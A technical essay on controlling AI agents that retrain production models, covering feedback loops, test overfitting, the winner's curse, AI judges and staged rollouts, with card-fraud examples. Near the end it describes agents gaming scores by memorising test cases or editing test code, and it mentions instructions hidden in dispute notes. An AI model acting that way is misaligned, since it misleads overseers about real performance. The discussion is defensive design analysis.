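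Unlike LinUCB, a language-model agent could read an analyst's note about a new scam and connect it to an alarm. But on any day when 500 features produce five false alarms, it could also build a plausible case for retraining. The issuer should let the agent recommend an unscheduled retraining only if it names the evidence, and should later check how often that evidence proved real.

### When a fraud model trains on its own blocks

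A decision system affects the records that its successor learns from. Suppose the issuer labels every blocked payment as fraud. Each day it adds 5,000 blocked payments to the 200 missed frauds that chargebacks later confirm, for a total of 5,200 fraud labels. Of these, 4,200 (81%) are wrong because they belong to legitimate payments that the system blocked.

If the system labels every blocked payment as fraud, the next model will learn to imitate the old one's mistakes. Suppose customers travelling in one country make 1,000 payments a day, of which 10 are fraudulent, and the model blocks 300. The training data will show a fraud rate of at least 30% among these customers instead of 1%. The new model will probably block more of their payments, which will create more false labels for the model after that.

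Leaving out the blocked payments removes the false labels but also most of the real fraud, because the model blocks 800 of the 1,000 frauds each day. A model trained on the remaining 200 would see few examples of the obvious kinds of fraud. The issuer needs other sources of labels, such as customers who confirm by text message that they made a blocked payment, and analysts who investigate a sample. It could also let a second random sample of blocked payments through for training, separate from the one it uses for measurement. The issuer should record where each label came from and never count a block by itself as fraud.

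Recent payments cause a further error. If the agent trains on the last 60 days of payments, the data include about 12,000 frauds that the model missed. Roughly 3,000 of them have not yet led to a chargeback, so they look like good payments. These are also the newest frauds, which retraining should teach the model to catch.

### From exposure to clicks to training

Recommenders have a similar problem, because people can click only on what they see. Suppose a platform shows one video to 900 people and another to 100, and 10% of each audience clicks. The first video gets 90 clicks and the second gets 10. A model trained on click totals would treat the first as nine times as popular and keep showing it more often.

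Pólya's urn, a standard model from probability theory, shows how large this effect can be. Two equally appealing videos start with one click each, and the platform shows each new viewer one of them, with a probability equal to its share of past clicks. In the long run, the first video's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. In half of all runs, one video ends up with more than three-quarters of the clicks. Real recommenders use many more signals, but the same mechanism applies wherever past clicks determine future exposure.

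Engineers can correct for exposure by dividing each video's clicks by its probability of being shown. Both videos then score the same, since 90 / 0.9 = 100 and 10 / 0.1 = 100. The correction fails for videos the platform never shows and gives erratic results for those it rarely shows. A platform should therefore fill a small share of places at random and record the probabilities. As with the card issuer's random release, the agent should not control that share.

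### What past prices leave out

A pricing model learns about demand only at the prices the firm has charged. Suppose a shop has always sold a product for between $9.50 and $10.50, and sells about 100 a day at $10. Two formulas fit its records almost equally well:

| Price | Daily sales if demand is 200 − 10 × price | Daily sales if demand is 1,000 / price |
|---|---|---|
| $9.50 | 105.0 | 105.3 |
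| $10.00 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| $10.50 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| $15.00 | 50.0 | 66.7 |

If daily sales typically vary by 10 units, the shop would need thousands of days of data to tell the formulas apart within this range. Yet they lead to very different prices. If each unit costs the shop $6, profit under the first formula is highest at a price of $13. Under the second, profit keeps rising with the price, so an agent that relied on it would charge as much as its limits allowed.

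When a shop's pricing agent learns from data that cover only a narrow range of prices, frequent retraining doesn't help and can make the problem worse. As the agent becomes more confident about one price, it tries fewer alternatives, so the new data cover an even narrower range. The shop can learn more by charging randomly chosen prices in some local markets, within bounds that people set.

Sales records can also understate demand. Kazemzadeh and Naderi stress that sales during a shortage do not show how much customers wanted to buy. If a shop sells all 80 units it has, a model that treats 80 as the demand may wrongly indicate that the price was too high.

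### When retraining settles and when it doesn't

These loops are examples of performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gave the subject its main definitions. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises when a firm uses model θ. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on D(θ). A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θ is performatively stable if it is the best model for D(θ), so that retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

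A hypothetical lender predicts the same default rate for every borrower. It charges more when it expects more defaults, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default. The actual default rate is 6% plus half the predicted rate. If the lender first predicts 6%, it observes 9%. After retraining, it predicts 9% and observes 10.5%. The next retraining raises the prediction to 10.5%, and the lender observes 11.25%. Further retraining moves the prediction towards 12%, where it matches the observed rate and retraining no longer changes it.

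The predictions settle because the data respond only moderately to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a review of the field, state the general condition as

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data change when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. When the condition holds, each retraining reduces the distance to the stable model by at least a constant factor. The lender uses squared error, so γ / β is 1, and its ε is 0.5, so the distance halves with each retraining. If defaults instead rose by 1.2 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the prediction, ε would be 1.2 and the predictions would climb from 6% to 13.2%, then to 21.8%, and keep rising.

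A stable model can have a larger error than an unstable one. At the stable prediction of 12%, the lender's average squared error is 0.106. If the model predicted that nobody would default, 6% of borrowers would, and the error would be 0.060. That prediction is six percentage points too low, but its performative risk is lower because it causes fewer defaults. It is also unstable, since the next retraining would raise it to 6%. A team that checked only whether its model had stopped changing would choose the 12% prediction despite its larger error.

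The optimal model is optimal only in that it has the lowest prediction error. A recommender might reduce its error by narrowing people's tastes until they became easy to predict, which few users would want. People should therefore still use the outcome measure they chose to decide whether a model is worth using.

Later work gives reason to doubt that a real system will settle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the theorem requires the loss to have a minimum curvature, not just to be convex, and the losses of many production models don't meet that requirement. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that firms often act on a threshold, as the card issuer does, and gives an example in which no stable model exists. Something similar could happen in fraud detection. If the model blocks large suspicious payments, thieves switch to small ones, and once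 it learns to block those, they switch back.

*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to several decision-makers whose models affect one another's data, such as competing retailers. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes an approach that starts from what each person wants to achieve, whereas performative prediction assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model. The goal-based approach may suit fraud better, because a thief may abandon a method as soon as it stops working.

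The issuer can't verify the theorem's condition for a large fraud model, but it can track how many decisions change after each retraining. If the number keeps falling, the model may be settling. If it stays high while customers' behaviour seems steady, the retraining itself may be causing the changes, and the issuer should investigate before retraining again.

### Broken feeds and deliberate manipulation

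A broken data feed can set off any trigger or keep it from firing. If a payment processor starts reporting amounts in cents instead of dollars, every purchase will look a hundred times larger, and a drift trigger will prompt retraining on the faulty data. If the processor that supplies a quarter of the chargebacks stops sending them, missed fraud will appear to fall from 200 cases a day to 150. A performance trigger would then not fire even if fraud rose.

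The remedy is to quarantine suspect records, keeping them out of training until someone has checked them. In Kazemzadeh and Naderi's design, a local fault holds back only the affected series while the others continue, and any total must come with a note of what is missing. The system also stores when each event happened and when the information became available, so the card issuer can reconstruct what information its agent had when it trained a particular model. The design is untested in real use, but these precautions require few resources.

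Some people create bad data deliberately. For example, some cardholders dispute purchases they really made, and some sellers buy fake clicks. These attacks can work because confirmed labels are scarce. If criminals filed 50 false disputes a day, they would make up a fifth of the issuer's fraud labels from payments that went through. Frequent retraining also helps attackers, because they see the effect of each attempt sooner.

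The issuer can limit how much any one merchant, customer or device contributes to the training data, and can quarantine sudden bursts of similar labels. If the agent reads dispute notes or merchant names, someone could hide instructions to it in them. The rules on training data should therefore be written in code the agent cannot change, so they hold even if the text misleads it.

### Rules for people to set

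People should decide five matters before the agent retrains anything.

- **Allowed data sources.** A named owner approves each source of inputs and labels. Dropping records counts as a change of source, because an agent can alter a model as much by removing data as by adding them.
- **Minimum label age.** For the card issuer this is 30 days, and it applies to good and fraudulent payments alike. If the agent added recent frauds as soon as cardholders reported them but left out recent good payments, the newest data would seem to consist entirely of fraud. The emergency rule for new fraud patterns covers the gap.
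- **Quarantine.** The agent may quarantine suspect records at once, but only a person may release or delete them. It needs approval to hold back more than 1% of a day's payments, so that it cannot use quarantine to remove inconvenient cases.
- **Frequency.** The issuer already allows at most one retraining or threshold change a week. The interval must also be longer than the time needed to train and validate a model. In Dasari's simulations, when a retraining took 520 steps and the schedule called for one every 500, the system skipped every second retraining.
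- **Result.** Retraining produces "a candidate, not an automatic replacement", as Kazemzadeh and Naderi put it. A date, an alarm or an agent's recommendation can start the training, but the production model stays in place until the candidate has passed tests that the agent did not choose.

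## Testing a new model when the AI that proposed it also judges it

Even a test that people chose can mislead them if an agent uses it hundreds of times. Repeated use fits the candidate models to the test data. Choosing the best of many noisy results exaggerates the gain, and if the winner becomes the new baseline, the error in its score affects every later comparison. Human developers make the same mistakes, but agents such as YouTube's run far more experiments, and an agent that also judges the results may record every lucky score as progress.

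### Overfitting the test set

A test set gives a fair estimate only if nobody used it to build the model. Once an agent adjusts a candidate model in response to its test score, the next candidate depends partly on the test data, so its score will tend to be too high. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect on data that contained no pattern. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. They selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a model. No model's true accuracy could exceed 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the test set. The error came from using the test set twice, first to choose the attributes and then to score the model.

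An agent can overfit without seeing any of the correct answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50% and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 lists and 4,000 test cases, the attacker would keep about 500 lists, with an average score of about 50.6%. Their majority vote would score about 61% on the test but do no better than a coin toss on new cases. An updating agent is unlikely to try this deliberately, but it follows much the same procedure if it keeps every small change that scores slightly better and then combines the changes.

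Repeated use does not always do this much damage. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions to a real competition. But those submissions came from 200 teams, an average of about nine each. A single agent running 100 tests a week would reach 1,785 in about 18 weeks and could learn from every score.

### The winner's curse

Testing every candidate on fresh data would prevent overfitting, but the candidate with the best result would still tend to have been lucky. Suppose the card issuer compares models by the combined daily cost of missed fraud and wrongful refusals, which is $51,000 for the production model. When two models are equally good, the measured difference in their daily costs varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $1,000. The agent promotes any candidate that appears to save more than $2,000 a day, or two standard deviations.

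The agent tests 1,000 candidates, none of which has any real effect, and measures the baseline afresh each time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected number of passes is

1,000 × P(Z > 2) = 1,000 × 0.0228 ≈ 23,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The expected combined gain of those that pass is

1,000 × φ(2) = 1,000 × 0.054 = 54 standard deviations,

where φ(2) is the height of the normal curve at 2. The agent would report savings of $54,000 a day, more than the production model costs altogether, and the real saving would be zero.

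One independent repeat test removes most of these false passes. Each worthless candidate has a 2.28% chance of passing again, so the expected number falls from 23 to about 0.5. The chance that at least one passes both tests is still 40%. The repeat also rejects some real improvements. A candidate that truly saves $3,000 a day has an 84% chance of passing one test but only a 71% chance of passing both.

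Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show how to estimate how much of a winner's lead is real. If the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of *s*, and the errors in their own scores have a standard deviation of *e*, the expected real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

If *s* is $500 and *e* is $700, the share is about a third, so a candidate that looks $1,500 better than the average candidate is probably about $500 better.

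To measure the effect, Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving maths problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small, reused set of test items. The researchers then scored the resulting instructions on 600 other items. The final scores on the reused items were 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

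Gains were still exaggerated when a newer model started from good instructions. With 16 items, the reported gains were 12.5 points on questions and 14.1 on bank queries, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on questions and did not change on bank queries.

### When a lucky result becomes the new baseline

A false promotion does little harm if the candidate is as good as the old model, but many candidates are worse. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the version they would have replaced. If each of the issuer's 1,000 candidates actually cost $500 a day more than the model it would replace, about six would still pass. Together they would raise the true cost by about $3,100 a day, while the agent would report savings of about $14,400.

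The problem changes if the agent stores the winner's lucky score as the score later candidates must beat, instead of measuring the baseline again. A candidate that passes despite being no better than the old baseline appears to save about $2,400 a day. On average, half of that comes from the candidate's good luck and half from the old baseline's bad luck, so the stored score makes the new baseline look $1,200 a day cheaper than it is.

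Suppose the agent then finds a candidate that really saves $2,000 a day. It would have a 50% chance of passing if it were compared with a fresh measurement of the baseline, but it has less than a 5% chance against the stored score. The stored score is also high enough to stop nearly all further worthless candidates, so the log would contain one impressive gain followed by a long run of failures. The issuer might conclude that nobody could improve the model further.

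There is some evidence for both patterns. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) used one language model to propose edits to another's instructions when no large improvement was available. Every edit that raised the score on the same 40 problems was kept. Each run kept 13 to 21 edits, and 72% to 100% of them showed no gain in a separate check. The smallest model whose instructions were edited lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Hu and Tang saw a loss on one task in their early runs but could not reproduce it in their main study.

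Hu and Tang found signs that a lucky score makes a selected version harder to beat. With 16 test items, changes that beat an already selected version overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points their model predicted for fresh items. They call this possible mechanism lock-in, but their analysis does not isolate the cause.

### AutoLR's KEEP ratchet

Zhang and colleagues identified the same risk in AutoLR, NetEase's system for improving recommendation models. They call it the KEEP ratchet, after the label that the software gives to a candidate that becomes the new baseline. The software decides after a single offline evaluation:

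| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The candidate worsens a guardrail metric by more than the allowed amount | Discard it |
| Its score beats the baseline's by at least the upper threshold | KEEP: make it the new baseline |
| Its gain lies between the lower and upper thresholds | PACK: save it, but leave the baseline alone |
| Its gain is smaller than the lower threshold | Discard it |

The score combines measures of clicks and watch time. The records of past thresholds are incomplete, so Zhang and colleagues applied a reference threshold of 0.001 to the archive. The interquartile range of the measured gains (the spread of the middle half) was 0.00126 in the first feed and 0.00120 in the second, so the threshold was slightly smaller than the ordinary spread between candidates. In the first feed, 4.7% of candidates exceeded the threshold and the software kept 3.82%. In the second, 8.5% exceeded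 it and the software kept 5.03%.

These figures are not enough to determine how many of the promotions were lucky, because the spread mixes real differences with noise. That number depends on how much the result varies when the same comparison is run twice. If noise gave the measured gain a standard deviation of 0.0005, about 36 of 1,583 worthless candidates would exceed the threshold by chance, roughly half as many as the software kept. With a standard deviation of 0.0003, the expected number would be less than one.

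AutoLR's software has an optional setting that takes noise into account. It raises the threshold to

max(τ, λσ),

where τ is the fixed threshold, σ measures the variation between repeated runs and λ is a chosen multiple. In the configuration that Zhang and colleagues audited, noise calibration was switched off and the archive held no reusable estimate of σ. The software fell back on the fixed threshold instead of refusing to promote.

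Zhang and colleagues say that the archive can establish the mechanism but not its effect. It cannot separate real progress from accumulated luck, diminishing returns or changes in candidate quality. They do not estimate the rate of false promotions, and they do not claim that a gain of 0.001 is statistically significant or that the threshold was the best choice.

As a safeguard, Zhang and colleagues propose that the software may not change the baseline without a valid noise estimate and a repeat evaluation that confirms the gain. Until then, it would save the candidate under PACK. They have not built or tested this. The rule is sensible, because a few days' delay does much less harm than months of comparisons with a bad baseline. But a repeat on the same test data would show only how much the result varies between runs. If the candidate happened to suit those data, it would probably pass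 again.

At NetEase, the immediate danger is wasted experiments, since people control live tests and full release. The card issuer lets some changes go live without individual approval, so a ratchet there could affect customers directly.

### Limiting what each test reveals

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy for overfitting, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the agent can't use small gains due to chance to guide its next submission. In their analysis, the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows at most with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would multiply an ordinary leaderboard's possible error by 10 and the upper limit on the Ladder's error by about 1.3.

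Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, at one standard error of the difference. A candidate that is no real improvement could exceed that margin about 15% of the time, and they describe the test as mainly heuristic. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that a more aggressive attack could still overfit the Ladder badly on a small test set, because the Ladder reveals the best score so far. The paper suggests reporting an estimate from a random resample of the test data instead. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) also adds randomness and proves a smaller worst-case error. A lucky score can still do harm under these methods, because once it is the best so far, later candidates must beat it.

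Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout. "Holdout" here means test data kept out of training, not a holdout group of customers. The agent can query these data only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares the training score with the holdout score. If the two are close, the program returns the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering queries.

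This prevented overfitting in the experiment with random labels, but the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 percentage points. That is too imprecise for the card issuer, because a model that misses 240 frauds out of 1,000 instead of 200 has a recall 4 points lower, and the program might not detect the difference. The guarantee also holds only if all the data come from one unchanging source, but fraudsters keep changing their methods.

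A simpler option is to tell the agent only whether each candidate passed. Thirteen weekly tests, about as many as fit into a 90-day approval, can produce at most 2¹³ = 8,192 different sequences of answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that letting the agent adapt to these answers multiplies the chance of a misleading result by at most 8,192. Suppose the test set contains 10,000 known frauds. For a model chosen in advance, the chance that the measured recall is 3 points too high is at most e⁻¹⁸, or about 1 in 66 million. However the agent used the answers, the chance would stay below about 1 in 8,000. If the agent saw exact scores, it could learn far more about the test data from each attempt.

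### Deciding when the evidence is strong enough

An ordinary significance test assumes the analyst checks the result once. If an agent checks ten times as the data come in and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%. Always-valid inference, also called anytime-valid inference, allows any number of checks.

ZayxShawn's version runs the candidate and the baseline on the same cases and bets on the candidate wherever only one of them is right. The stake starts at 1, and each bet risks half of the current stake, so a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The candidate passes when the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better than the baseline, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting that high.

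ZayxShawn hid one real improvement among noisy edits. The test accepted only that improvement, while 30% to 42% of the changes accepted by the ordinary rule were false. However, the guarantee covers each candidate separately, so 1,000 worthless candidates could still produce up to 50 false promotions. The test also misses small gains. If each bet is half the stake, the stake tends to grow only when the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements, so a candidate that won 55% would probably never pass. If each bet is a tenth of the stake, that candidate would typically pass after about 600 disagreements.

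Counting wins can also favour the wrong model. The card issuer's earlier candidate is right about 960 of the 1,000 payments on which it and the production model disagree, so it would pass almost at once. But at the values the issuer has set for each kind of error, it costs $52,200 a day, compared with $51,000 for the production model. The issuer should test the difference in cost, because the number of wins doesn't reflect how expensive each mistake is.

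Stricter rules for accepting a new model do not always produce better models. Hu and Tang compared several with the rule of keeping whatever scored better, and none improved the final result over a whole run. On the question-sorting task, a standard significance test lost 7.4 points of real gain with one model and 12.3 with another. Choosing on half of the items and confirming on the other half led to a final result 1.6 points lower on average, a difference that chance could explain.

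These results come from instructions that a model could rewrite in the next round without harming anyone. A fraud model starts refusing customers' payments as soon as it goes live, so the issuer has more reason to accept missing a few improvements.

Hu and Tang recommend a separate audit. Scoring the first and current versions on just 64 items not used for selection removed the average exaggeration in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, and they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

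Fresh data are the most direct remedy for overfitting, and the issuer receives new confirmed outcomes every day. But fresh data prevent the winner's curse only if the issuer uses them to confirm a choice the agent has already made. If the agent used them to pick the best of 100 candidates, the winner would still score well partly because of luck.

### Whether a second AI is an independent judge

A firm might ask another AI to check the agent's work. Language models tend to rate their own output too highly, which researchers call self-preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites research on older models, including GPT-4, in which models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews later studies in which AI judges favoured models that were from their own family or behaved like them. Some of these higher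 ratings may be deserved, because a strong model's own answers are often better. Researchers therefore try to separate bias from quality by using tasks whose answers they can verify.

Judges can also make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In a larger collection of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often in both collections. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so buying the judge from another supplier helps less than a firm might expect.

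Kim and colleagues then used individual models to grade the others. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Adding more judges may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

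Suppose the issuer's agent approves 10% of harmful candidates. A second judge with the same error rate and independent mistakes would reduce this to 1%. If the judge repeated half of the agent's mistakes, 5% would get through. The studies used exam questions, CVs and similar tasks, so nobody knows what share of the agent's mistakes a second judge would repeat on fraud models. The issuer can estimate this share by having the judge assess old candidates whose results are now known and counting how many of the agent's mistakes it repeats.

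A second AI can still help if it sees different evidence. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, had an agent improve a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. Two candidates scored almost the same overall, 0.6774 and 0.6767, but the higher-scoring one lowered accuracy in a northern forest region by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the other. A separate program sent the regional results to a judge, which rejected the higher-scoring candidate.

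The agent and the judge both used GPT-5.5, so the benefit came from separating their roles and giving the judge the regional figures. Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as one clear case and do not estimate how often such a judge would change the outcome. For the card issuer, the equivalent would be to show the judge how many good payments were refused in each customer group.

### When an agent exploits the scoring

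An agent can also raise its score without improving the model. According to ZayxShawn, the developers of several self-modifying agents list this as an unsolved problem. Srinivasan and Paragiri warn that an agent may exploit test answers that have leaked into the training data, or make the visible tests pass while breaking something that no test covers. At the card issuer, an agent with access to the test data could train a model to memorise the cards with known fraud. If it could edit the test code, it could remove the payments that the model gets wrong from the test. A second AI that saw only the final score would approve either model.

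### A test protocol the agent cannot edit

The card issuer can prevent most of these errors by keeping the test out of the agent's control. The figures below are illustrative.

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Code | Runs under an account that the agent cannot use; the agent submits only a finished model |
| Selection data | The agent may use them as often as it likes to compare candidates |
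| Confirmation data | Payments at least 30 days old, on cards that the issuer keeps out of training; the agent never sees them before the test, and after one use they join the selection data |
| Audit data | Nobody uses them to choose a candidate; every 90 days, the issuer compares the production model on them with the last version that a person approved |
| Baseline | The test code measures the production model again, on the same payments as the candidate |
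| Pass mark | The head of fraud risk sets it before training starts: the existing limits on missed fraud and refused payments and, for a claimed improvement, a saving of more than two standard deviations |
| Result | The agent learns only whether the candidate passed |
| Attempts | One submission a week; the log also counts every candidate that the agent tried and dropped |
| Repeat | A claimed improvement must pass again, after a new training run and on different payments, before it becomes the baseline |
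| Missing data or noise estimate | The candidate waits and the production model stays in place |
| AI judge | May send a candidate to a person, but cannot pass one |

The fixed test set from the list of pre-authorised changes can stay as a check that new models still catch known frauds. The issuer should replace it at each 90-day renewal, before repeated use makes its results unreliable.

Routine retraining is meant to keep the model up to date, so the retrained model only has to stay within the limits. Proving an improvement takes much longer. For the two models that differ by 40 missed frauds a day, three months of the random 1% release would give an estimated cost difference with a standard deviation of about $1,000. The issuer therefore cannot verify an agent's weekly claims of saving $2,000 a day.

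The issuer can check its noise estimate by retraining the production model many times with different random seeds and comparing pairs of the copies. No copy has a real advantage over another, so about 2 in 100 comparisons should show a saving of more than two standard deviations. If 10 in 100 do, the noise estimate is too low and the pass mark is too easy to reach.

The issuer should also submit a candidate it knows is bad, such as the one that misses 240 frauds a day. It should do this twice, once with the candidate alone and once with a persuasive report from the agent, and the candidate should fail both times.

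## Releasing a new model in stages and rolling it back

Offline tests run a candidate model only on past payments. In live use, the data may arrive in a slightly different format, the servers may slow down at busy times, and thieves may change their methods once the new model starts making decisions. Some candidates will also have passed the tests by luck. Firms therefore release a new model in stages, to more customers each time, and keep an earlier version ready in case they need it.

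### What each stage can detect

A release usually begins with shadow running, in which the candidate model scores live cases but the production model still makes every decision. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends this stage because it tests the candidate under real workloads, which a fixed offline test set doesn't reproduce.

Shadow running also lets the card issuer count exactly how many payments the candidate would block. If the count were 5,500 a day instead of 5,000, the issuer would know the same evening. After 30 days, chargebacks would show which of the production model's missed frauds the candidate would have stopped. Frauds that only the production model stops lead to no chargebacks, because the model blocks the payments. The random 1% release provides a little evidence about these frauds, but to learn more the issuer has to let the candidate make real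 decisions.

A canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new model. The share need not be random, and a firm may start with one server or region, because the aim is to find serious faults before they reach many people.

A randomised live test needs comparable groups to measure how much better or worse the candidate is. The issuer should assign each card, not each payment, to a model, or a thief could retry a stolen card until the more lenient model handled the payment. AgentX, Kuaishou's system for improving its recommender, assigns people by user ID, or by device if they are not logged in. If this leaves a choice of groups, it picks those that matched best before the test.

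AgentX also uses CUPED, a method that reduces noise by adjusting for past behaviour. If viewing time before a test has a correlation of 0.7 with viewing time during it, the adjustment removes 49% (0.7²) of the variance, so the test needs about half as many users. CUPED would help the issuer much less, because most cards have no history of fraud.

Full release can have effects that no smaller stage could. Thieves have little reason to study a model that covers 1% of cards, and competitors may ignore a price change in three shops. After full release, the issuer should therefore keep its holdout group and keep the old model scoring in the background.

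### What a 1% canary can tell the card issuer

The production model misses 200 frauds a day, so a canary on 1% of cards would see about 2. Suppose the candidate misses 50% more, which would mean 3 a day in the canary. The issuer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference in a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. The other 99% of cards give a precise figure for the production model, so nearly all the noise comes from the canary. A count of rare events has a standard deviation of about the square root of its average, and the number of days needed is therefore

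(1.96 × √2 + 0.84 × √3)² / (3 − 2)² ≈ 18.

The issuer must then wait another 30 days for the last chargebacks, so it gets its answer after about seven weeks.

A clean first day is therefore almost no evidence about how much fraud the candidate misses. Even if the issuer could confirm fraud immediately, a candidate that missed 50% more frauds than the current model would show two or fewer missed frauds on its first day 42% of the time.

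The first day is much better at revealing faults. The canary handles about 10,000 payments and blocks about 50, so a candidate that blocked 100 would stand out. An error that affected one payment in 1,000 would occur about ten times, but one that affected one in 100,000 would probably not occur at all.

Larger shares give faster answers. These are the approximate numbers of days of payments the issuer would need, before the 30-day wait:

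| Share of cards under the candidate | Missed frauds a day at the production model's rate | Days to detect 50% more missed fraud | Days to detect 20% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 18 | 105 |
| 5% | 10 | 4 | 22 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| 50% | 100 | 1 | 4 |

The last column describes the candidate from the first section, which misses 240 frauds a day. A 1% canary would need more than 90 days, the length of the agent's approval, to detect that increase.

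A larger test also exposes more people to a bad model. If the issuer split its cards evenly for four days, this candidate would let through about 80 extra frauds. If the test kept running while the issuer waited for chargebacks, the total would reach about 680. The issuer should therefore return every card to the production model after four days, while it waits for the chargebacks.

By the time the chargebacks have arrived, the candidate is a month old and probably needs retraining. The issuer cannot run such long tests on a model it retrains every week, so it should reserve them for redesigns and other changes that need a person's approval. A routinely retrained model can spend a day in shadow and a day as a canary, which catches crashes and sudden jumps in blocked payments. The issuer has to rely on the offline test and the limits on the size of each change to protect against missed fraud.

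The issuer can shorten a canary by scoring all payments with both models. Suppose the candidate stops 50 frauds a day that the production model misses, but misses 150 that the production model stops. The issuer can count the 50 almost exactly from the cards still under the production model. It then needs the canary only to find out whether the candidate's new misses exceed 50 a day across all cards, which is one every two days in a 1% canary. If the true number is 150, about a week of payments should be enough.

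Even when the candidate is sound, a canary delays a useful update. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a two-stage canary that first sent 20% of cases to the candidate and then all of them, while the old model kept scoring in the background. Each stage waited for a set number of confirmed outcomes, so the system went through the label delay twice. With their default settings, the two stages took up 3,700 of the roughly 6,390 cases in a full update cycle. When a retraining was penalized no more heavily than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams.

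That result is a good argument against long canaries for cheap, routine updates, but a weaker one against canaries in general, because those tests counted every wrong prediction equally. A model that refused every customer for an hour would have scored no worse than one that made the same number of mistakes scattered over a year. The issuer should at least copy the rule for missing data, under which the system restores the old model and alerts a person if confirmed outcomes stop arriving and the stage runs out of time.

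### AgentX's release rules

Kuaishou's AgentX applies several controls before an agent's change reaches full traffic. An engineering whitelist limits which parameters an agent may change and excludes scheduling and serving controls. New features must be off by default. The system keeps each new setting at limited exposure for a minimum period and halts the rollout if monitoring detects instability. The launch agent is instructed to trigger the rollout only when a user explicitly authorises it, but, as with YouTube's guardrails, such an instruction is weaker than a check in code.

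The guardrails are deliberately flexible. Each part of the business has its own, and a few stability measures apply everywhere. AgentX combines several business objectives into one score, so it doesn't reject a candidate model just because one measure fell. A candidate that crosses a threshold usually goes to a person. Severe deterioration still blocks it, but a candidate with a large gain and moderate harm can go to an exception review.

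According to *AgentX*, the purpose is to avoid rejecting good candidates because of noise. The concern is reasonable. If a firm tested 20 independent guardrail metrics at the 5% level and rejected any candidate that failed one, it would reject about 64% of harmless candidates (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

The drawback of a combined score is that gains for some people can offset harm to others. Suppose a candidate fraud model stops 50 more frauds a day, which the card issuer values at $7,500, but also refuses 1,000 more good payments, which it counts as a $5,000 cost. The combined score improves by $2,500 a day. If all 1,000 payments belong to customers travelling abroad, the candidate would break the issuer's limit of 5% more refusals in any customer group, but it would still pass on the combined score.

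In one AgentX experiment with this kind of conflict, an agent proposed ranking videos higher if people tended to share, save or replay them. In the first live test, watch time per person rose by 0.034%, but the number of active devices fell by 0.023%, average use among people aged 18 to 30 fell by 0.032%, and the variety of videos declined slightly. The Evaluation Agent judged the gain unreliable and sent the idea back. The revised version counted these signals only above a threshold and adjusted their weight to how active each user was. It raised watch time by 0.071%, and the developers report that the guardrails for user experience stayed stable. They give no new figures for young adults or variety, so it is unclear whether those losses disappeared.

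Under the exception path, a candidate model should have to repeat its gain in a second test before anyone accepts harm in return, because the largest measured gains are also the most likely to be partly due to luck. The cumulative limit on the agent's other changes should also cover exceptions, because their effects add up.

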